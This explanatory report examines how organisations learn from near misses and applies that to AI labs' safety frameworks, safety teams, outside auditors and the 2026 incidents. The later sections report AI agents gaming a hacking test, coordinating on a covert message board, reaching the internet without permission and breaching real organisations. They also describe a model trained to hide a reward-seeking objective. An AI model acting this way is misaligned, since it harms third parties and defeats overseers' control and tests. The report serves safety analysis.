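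Health care has had the most trouble turning reports into changes. Carl Macrae, who studied airline safety investigators before he turned to hospitals, argues that health services copied aviation's databases but not its tradition of investigation. Airlines usually have an independent safety team that answers to the board, while hospital staff often have to report to a manager who may discipline them, and many hear nothing afterwards. Falls made up about a fifth of 1.7 million reports to the national system, so analysts spent time on a common hazard that hospitals could have counted in other ways.

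*Opportunities for incident reporting* is a reply to Macrae from a group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from general practice and other primary care. The group agrees that the solution is not to collect ever more reports, but sees an opportunity to seek them from particular professions. A later article by Sehgal calls the impact of health reporting systems mixed. The disagreement is about how much can be learned from the reports themselves. If reports only prompt investigations, an organisation with too few investigators gains nothing by continuing to collect more.

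### Learning from failures and from lucky escapes

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared what organisations learn from success and from failure in the space launch industry, where it is usually obvious whether a launch has succeeded. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After one year, organisations retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, about 70 per cent of the lessons of failure would remain after three years, and 4 per cent of the lessons of success.

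These percentages are estimates from a statistical model, since nobody can measure an organisation's knowledge directly. Organisations that failed badly may also have stopped launching, which would leave the better learners in the data. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) notes that the researchers did not rule out learning from success in other industries. The launch industry also had 426 failures to learn from, roughly one launch in 11, and an organisation that guards against a catastrophe cannot wait for that many.

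Near misses should help organisations learn about rare failures, but people often learn the wrong lesson from them. In a study by Dillon and Tinsley (2008), *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, participants rated the manager of a space mission that had escaped disaster by luck nearly as well as a manager whose mission had gone smoothly. In another exercise, participants were more likely to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather if they knew that earlier missions had survived similar dangers. NASA's managers treated foam strikes on the space shuttle much the same way. When foam hit a booster on a flight of the shuttle Atlantis in 2002, the mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate the strike before another one destroyed Columbia the next year.

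Some near misses do make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examined decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and storms near oil rigs. People took precautions if an event looked like a disaster that had almost happened, but relaxed if it looked like one that had not happened. The wording of an incident report can therefore change how readers respond to the incident. For example, "The agent tried an expired key and failed" presents the near miss at the imaginary AI lab as a success for the lab's security, while "Only an expiry date stopped the agent from switching off a check" presents it as a warning.

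Managers influence whether staff report near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders emphasised both safety and the project's importance. The shuttle Columbia flew at a time when staff reported few near misses.

Organisations also gradually forget the lessons of serious errors. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on drug companies. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Afterwards they applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published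 more articles linked to new clinical trials. Over time they became less cautious and returned to other goals, which led to new errors.

The researchers blame the decline on staff turnover, reorganisations, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without trouble. Polidoro says that not one data point in their sample showed a company equally good at safety and its other goals. But a company that has just withdrawn a drug may apply for fewer patents because it has less money, and patents measure how much a company invents, not how well it imagines failures. The study is better evidence that companies focused most on safety just after a failure, whereas a team looking for unprecedented dangers would want them to do so beforehand.

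### Why a rising count can be good news

For a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson examined eight hospital units to learn whether better teams make fewer drug errors. The better-led units had higher recorded error rates, and she suspected that their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. An observer who did not know the error rates then studied how openly staff in each unit talked about errors, and his ranking closely matched the recorded rates. Eight units is a small sample, but the finding shows how a manager who judges teams by their recorded errors could punish the wrong one. For example, a ward that makes 40 errors and reports 60 per cent of them records 24, while a ward that makes 80 and reports 20 per cent records only 16.

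People who run reporting systems interpret both rises and falls in reports as encouraging. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA welcomed a surge in reports in 2023. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Air Charter Safety Foundation took a fall in reports as a sign that its members' precautions were working, but promised to check that people had not just grown tired of reporting.

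The number of reports also changes for reasons unrelated to honesty or danger. NASA's aviation system received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. The Flight Safety Foundation says air traffic controllers' share of NASA's reports rose from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent in 2010 and 2011, after controllers gained a new reporting programme. Their share later fell again. The FAA warns that some people may report mainly to reduce their blame for breaking a rule, while others do not know the system exists. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions against statistical claims based only on how often something appears in the reports.

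Dividing the number of events by the number of opportunities for them makes sites easier to compare, when someone has counted both. In the month of data from four airports that the airline researchers used, Atlanta had 21 near collisions and Memphis had 5. But Memphis had the higher rate, about one in 3,300 aircraft interactions compared with one in 12,000 at Atlanta. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* states that near collisions were 31 per cent more common at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, yet the counts it gives make Atlanta's rate about 11 per cent lower. Automatic sensors produced those counts, whereas organisations that rely on voluntary reports rarely know how many similar events went unreported.

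NASA tried to get reliable rates of safety events by surveying more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004. Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reports that the National Research Council judged the results unfit for measuring rates or trends. The council's findings, published by the National Academies, include implausibly large numbers of events and signs that pilots had rounded figures they could not remember.

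Units will report less if their organisation rewards low report counts, and will file trivial reports if it rewards high ones. A count that misleads managers can still be useful to an investigator. If the imaginary lab tells its testers about the stray key and they report ten more cases the next month, the lab has learned more about its agent, whether or not the danger has increased.

### Dangers that do not fit a category

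Peter Madsen told The Daily Universe that airlines probably pay more attention to near misses than any other industry (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). Airlines still overlook some near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and others', and after near misses with obvious signs of danger, but not after other near misses.

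Georgetown University explains that airlines learned from a near miss when it fitted a recognised category and events in that category had already caused accidents. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives fire on board and ice on the wings as examples. Airlines learned less from a plane that rolled along the runway when it should have been standing still, because this kind of event had not yet caused an accident. A failure that nobody has seen before meets neither condition, so an organisation could file reports of it under "other" for years.

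Familiarity can hide a danger just as well. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines plane ran off the end of a short runway at Burbank, California, broke through a fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before. In 2002, inspectors at Davis-Besse, the nuclear plant that had the warning in 1977, found that leaking acid had corroded a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Workers had seen deposits from such leaks for years. By then the plant had belonged to INPO for more than two decades and had access to reports from the whole industry.

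Good investigators can partly make up for this. In Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management*, Macrae describes the small teams that read tens of thousands of minor reports a year at larger airlines. Their official tools rate events by severity and frequency, but the teams distrust these ratings and look instead for signs that nobody fully understands or controls some part of the operation. When they find such a gap, they make it look as large as they can and send questions about it to people across the airline, from mechanics to executives.

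These investigators imagine possible failures and coordinate with other units as part of the same work. When a pilot confuses a radio call sign, the investigator asks what the confusion could lead to, and other units help her find out. She also shares doubts before she has a conclusion, which reduces the risk that everyone will settle on one interpretation too early. Macrae observed how investigators work but did not compare airlines that used these methods with airlines that did not, so his study cannot show how many accidents the methods prevent. The investigators' method also depends on reports, so somebody still has to think of the failures that produce no small warnings.

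### Conditions that AI does not share

Large commercial jets flew over 65 million hours in 2013 and had 16 fatal accidents, or about one for every four million hours, according to Macrae. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft along the same routes, so correcting one confusing chart protects all of them. AI labs, by contrast, have a few models each, which customers use for very different work. A weakness in one lab's coding agent may not exist in another's, or may take a form there that nobody recognises from the report.

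The technology also changes faster. An airliner design can stay in service for decades, while a lab may replace a model within months, before analysts have understood the reports about it. *Take Your Time?*, which examines space launches from 1957 to 2017, found that organisations generally learned more when they launched at shorter intervals. It also found that a slower pace helped after a recent failure and when launches were novel or complex, and much of what AI labs release is both novel and complex.

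People who could report AI near misses are also in a different position from pilots. The FAA can offer pilots leniency because it can take away their licences, but most AI engineers have no licence to lose. They may have more to fear from their employers, and a waiver like the FAA's would not protect them from that. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain also usually knows it and has a personal interest in preventing it from happening again, whereas an AI agent's near miss can go unnoticed because no one reads the log that recorded it.

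INPO's methods depended on companies that mostly served separate regions and could inspect one another without losing customers to a rival. They also shared an insurer, and a federal regulator could close their plants. Anyone copying these systems for AI would have to replace those conditions or manage without them.

AI labs have one advantage over airlines. An airline can't rerun the flight that narrowly missed the mountain, but a lab that has kept the model and its test environment can repeat a near miss thousands of times with slightly different instructions. The testers could replace the expired key with a working one in a sealed copy of the system and see what the agent does once it gets in.

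## How AI labs organise their safety teams

An AI lab can rerun a near miss thousands of times, but only if somebody notices it, has time for the trials and can get the result to someone with authority. Labs give much of this work to safety teams, which look for, measure or reduce the dangers of the lab's models. Many labs also publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Frameworks describe how companies intend to work, while evidence of what they do in practice comes largely from journalists, outside reviewers and departing staff, who each see only part of it.

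### Who judges a danger and who looks for new ones

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model with a High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with a Critical capability could create new ways of causing such harm, and also needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several parts of the company reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections, but top management makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

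Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for improving its safeguards. Staff experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

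Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and a company governance body decides whether the case is good enough.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
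| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, with comments from colleagues | Staff who write safety cases |
| Who decides | Top management | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A company governance body |

A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

All three frameworks give more detail on judging listed dangers than on finding unlisted ones. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, its first, set up a process for identifying unknown risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes a senior job that would involve anticipating harms as well as running the framework. Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes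 eight claims in its case about misaligned models, including that the company has thought of enough ways such models could cause harm.

Labs also search for failures by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outsiders from 29 countries tested its 2024 model GPT-4o before release. Labs now automate some of this work. Anthropic aimed to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for such discoveries. According to the company's own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system met this goal in October 2026. Such a system can find new routes to a danger the lab has already identified, but someone still has to think of other dangers to test for.

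### Following one warning through Anthropic's process

Suppose the imaginary lab's scenario writer worked at Anthropic when she wrote her page about the coding agent and the stray access key. The policy has a channel for staff reports, which can be anonymous and go to more than one recipient. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter. But the channel is for possible breaches of the policy, and a danger nobody has thought of wouldn't be one. The policy does not name anyone who must read her page, or anyone who can order a trial with a planted key. Anthropic may have unpublished internal procedures for both.

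If testers run the trial anyway and the agent uses the key, the result could belong in Anthropic's next Risk Report, under misaligned AI. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may follow six months later, so a result that comes just after one report's cutoff date might not be published for about seven months. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed, but one odd trial might not meet that standard.

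The writer has another chance to raise the concern when Anthropic asks staff to point out gaps in the draft report. Staff comments go with the draft to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and later to the board and the trust. This resembles the rule that lets either of two reviewers forward a warning, because the drafters cannot block an objection just by disagreeing with it. The policy does not specify whether the executives receive the comments in full or in summary.

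The policy also doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If both must approve a release, a warning that convinces either of them is enough to stop it. The board and the trust must approve too when the case for release relies heavily on the argument that competitors already pose similar risks.

After the decision, at least 200 employees receive the full report. Until July 2026 all staff with ordinary clearance received it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because some information is sensitive enough to need more compartmentalisation as the company grows. A tester who gets the redacted version might therefore miss the passage that would explain an entry in her log. The policy also does not require anyone to tell the scenario writer how her warning was handled, and poor feedback of this kind was one of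 the complaints about hospital reporting systems.

It is unclear when OpenAI must involve its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches customers, but adds only that their determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

Risk Reports can at least expose failures inside the company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. The threat had already been imagined, since biological weapons are among the most familiar dangers in any framework. The failure looks more like one of coordination, because the safeguard had not reached one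 part of the company's work. Anthropic's policy required the disclosure, because each report must discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous one.

### What named dangers leave out

Mengesha argues that frameworks divide dangers into separate categories and have no triggers for failures that cross between them. For example, a cyberattack could disable a research laboratory's biosafety controls. A model might also copy itself out of an AI lab's control without being able to improve itself, leaving the lab unsure how serious the situation was. The overlooked hazard at Browns Ferry, the cables, was also a connection between systems.

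The fault-tree experiments are another reason for concern, because people barely noticed when half of the named causes were missing. Those participants were judging cars, however, and a lab's safety staff may be more aware that their list is provisional. OpenAI puts less understood dangers in what it calls Research Categories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these include models that evade safety mechanisms or deliberately do badly on tests. The High and Critical thresholds don't apply to these categories. An agent that uses a stray key to switch off a check could fall into one of them at OpenAI, while at Anthropic the same behaviour could count towards a named threshold. How much attention a warning gets may therefore depend on how a lab defines its categories.

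Labs also deliberately remove dangers from their lists. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI planned to address it through rules on how customers use its products. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to show how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. This framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Lawmakers in effect restored a category that the company had removed, but staff now have two lists to reconcile.

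The argument for named categories is that they let people act together without first agreeing on everything. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the company's framework already required stronger safeguards during development, so nobody had to argue from scratch about whether the finding mattered. GovAI notes that company frameworks also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

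Common thresholds could help rival labs in the same way. Anthropic promises in its policy that if every competitor with a very capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay its own model until its precautions are at least as good. To keep that promise, it has to know which rivals have crossed the same threshold and what precautions they took, and it admits that it will often lack this information. A written threshold gives labs an agreed point at which to act, although unlike the known threshold in the climate games, it can't show them where the danger begins.

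Anthropic has moved away from precise requirements. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because they might miss emerging risks. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This resembles what economists call a multitasking problem, in which people favour the work that is easiest to measure. It is easier to check whether an assessment was on time than whether it was done well. The person who led the 2026 rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

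Anthropic's rewritten policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of a fixed list of safeguards. This makes it easier to account for dangers that nobody listed, but Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree widely about what makes a good argument. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, but it could still be right. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow, but it leaves open whether the change will do good overall.

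### Teams that merge and disappear

OpenAI has broken up or merged several safety teams since 2024. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had come second to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company put safety and research under one new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety left.

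Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." In both accounts, separate senior staff now lead the work on subjects such as biological risk and cyberattacks. OpenAI adds that they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The disagreement is partly about whether people who work on separate subjects but report to the same person are still a team.

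Specialists who work beside the people building a model should hear about problems earlier and get tests done faster. But the stray-key scenario involves both computer security and an AI agent evading control, so each specialist could reasonably leave it to another. As in Bendor and Hammond's example of the nine analysts, whether a warning gets through could depend solely on how the specialists are grouped. At OpenAI, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could combine the specialists' findings, if each specialist passes on even the worries that look minor within their own subject.

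Putting research and safety under one executive creates the kind of conflict of interest that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to remove at NASA. An executive who runs both can settle disagreements between them quickly, but also has a reason to favour research.

The reorganisations are weak evidence about which arrangement catches more dangers, because each changed several things at once and OpenAI has not published figures on the warnings its teams raised before and after. Former employees can describe how the changes felt, but people who resign in protest are not typical of the staff, and satisfied colleagues have less reason to speak publicly.

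### What colleagues and outsiders may see

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI had been investigating a leak about the design of its models. The three had raised concerns about designs that might make models harder to understand. Models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people monitor it, and Balesni wanted companies to agree to keep that reasoning open to monitoring. He and Korbak had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher.

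OpenAI said it fired the three for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak said colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and no published survey shows how widespread that fear is. Even if OpenAI was right, the firings can make staff more cautious unless they know exactly which conversations it allows. FBI agents before 2001 had a similar reason to keep quiet when they believed that sharing the wrong information could end a career.

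Labs have secrets worth protecting, but they have begun to give outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed permanent outside reviewers with access to a lab's tools and internal risk assessments, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, "employee-like access", but its staff may not share certain information, including the architecture of its models.

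ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will study the largest current training run of one type, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI hopes the assessors will find failures it has not anticipated.

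According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish something important it hears from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would let readers know that information is missing.

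Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics consider this far less than Altman promised. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

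With limited contact, assessors hear less of the staff's opinions and are more likely to form their own, but they need help finding the facts. A tester who remembers the expired key could direct them to three entries among thousands, but she might mention the key only in a casual conversation. Von Arx similarly says that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Under Anthropic's policy, outsiders who formally review its Risk Reports must have the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval and cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method of a Risk Report but agreed that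 the risk was low. If METR had reported only whether it accepted the conclusion, readers would not have learned that it questioned the method.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

An experiment at Anthropic tested how much access matters. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model but not what.

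During training, an automated scorer rates a model's answers, and like any measure it makes mistakes. Marks and colleagues gave their model invented documents about such mistakes, for example that scorers give higher ratings to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it had learned a general aim of getting high scores. It had also learned not to reveal that aim when asked.

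Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. They tested the model's behaviour, searched the data, and used tools to interpret what happens inside the model. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

This suggests that assessors need more than conversations with a model. OpenAI's agreements, which include access to training data and unfinished versions of models, are closer to the conditions in which the teams succeeded. But four teams and one model are very little evidence. Even if access made no difference, a single failure had a one in four chance of falling on the team with the least access. The search was also easier than it would be in practice, because the teams knew there was something to find. A safety team that doesn't know this and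 finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is safe or the search was poor.

The exercise combines imagination with a measurable result. Somebody has to invent a plausible failure, and the organisers can check whether others detect it, which they can't do with a disaster that has never happened. A lab could use such exercises to compare teams with different structures, or to find out whether a team that works from a list of named dangers misses a hidden failure that isn't on the list.

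### Old disasters and unknown rewards

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers have not learned from earlier disasters. They believe that people often knew about the hazards beforehand but that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. In their view, AI developers make such inaction more likely by treating their technology as too new for old safety lessons to apply. Developers then concentrate on what they can test, such as a model's benchmark score, although accidents often come from interactions between software, people and incentives.

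One of their examples is a healthcare program that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Its developers were worried about racial bias but didn't foresee that using cost would introduce it. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs.

Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner had already worked well in a military aircraft, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, and fatal accidents followed. Anthropic's August Risk Report similarly cites experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. The comparison is only partial, because Anthropic also cites tests of the current models and lists possible sudden changes in capabilities as a limitation. The report also contains a review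 by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which may share blind spots with the models it assesses.

Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles, self-examination after near misses and incentives for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for faults. But they reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI, which they think distract from the risks of real systems. This would rule out much of the work of imagining failures before they happen, even though they name limited imagination as a cause of poor risk perception. Their lessons also come from published accounts of disasters, which are subject to hindsight bias, as official inquiries are.

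It is unknown whether labs reward staff who persistently warn of possible failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not explain in their safety frameworks how they pay or promote safety staff, or whether someone can lose part of a bonus for a warning that delays a release. Many employees of AI companies hold shares or options, so they benefit financially if the company succeeds. Outsiders cannot tell whether safety researchers' pay offsets that incentive or adds to it. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and speed above safety, but the allegations are not court findings.

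Anthropic's roadmap comes closest to a published incentive. The company says it is meant to force progress on work that competes with immediate commercial priorities and requires several parts of the company to cooperate and sometimes make sacrifices. Because the goals are public, the company risks its reputation if it neglects them for commercial reasons. However, Anthropic chooses the goals and grades its own progress, and a goal such as beating a bug bounty is much easier to check than one such as imagining dangers nobody has listed.

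## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

Safety frameworks and roadmaps set out what AI labs plan to do. In 2026, models that several labs were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems, and the labs had to explain what they had actually done. The cases can be compared on whether anyone had foreseen such a failure, who held the relevant facts, how long others waited to hear about it, and what changed afterwards.

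| Case | When it happened | When the lab knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July; OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| A fourth breach by an Anthropic model | January | August or later | After 31 August |
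| Meta's breach | – | Late July | By 7 August |
| Three breaches by Google's Gemini | May | End of July | By 19 September |
| OpenAI's agents access an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September (Australian government) |

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report traces the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to behaviour its agents had developed two months earlier. In May, some agents in training had tasks they could not complete because they could not access the files they needed. They began leaving each other messages on an internal service meant only to supply them with software. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet without permission.

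OpenAI's staff saw parts of this three times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack. They saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents crashed the service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and closed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

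According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance in early July, although their own on-call staff had seen it about a week before. As at the FBI in 2001, the information had not reached the people who needed it. Better sharing might not have been enough, because the on-call staff knew about the board and judged it harmless. Signs of hacking are easy to dismiss during a hacking test, and somebody also had to ask what agents that could talk to each other might do next.

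On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Three days later, the companies compared evidence. OpenAI had found stolen login credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. After sharing these findings, the companies connected the two investigations in less than a day.

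Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and unusually persistent models. "Rare" is hard to accept given OpenAI's own figures. No model had ever solved 198 (22 per cent) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also studied for a decade how models cheat to get a high score. It knew that some tasks might be impossible and that models cheat, but did not expect agents in separate tests to start cheating together.

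### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board.

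Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk but gave the others useful information. In economic models of sharing, firms would have left such experiments to someone else. OpenAI says the agents did this because it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and the habit carried over to situations where it had not permitted collaboration. The agents' discoveries spread through their shared board within hours, while what OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June still had not reached the right leaders in July.

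The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

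The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded what staff saw in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. Wijk and colleagues therefore provide independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how the organisation failed.

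They also admit to a kind of conflict of interest that inquiries seldom mention. They knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this influenced some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

### One contractor and four AI labs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and had found three breaches by 24 July. On 27 July it notified the three organisations affected and Irregular, the security company that had built the tests. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

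In these tests, a model has to break into an imaginary company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a connection was open. One of the imaginary companies had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, affected 15 real systems.

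Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Google confirmed a similar case in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards the breaches involving all four labs as a single issue.

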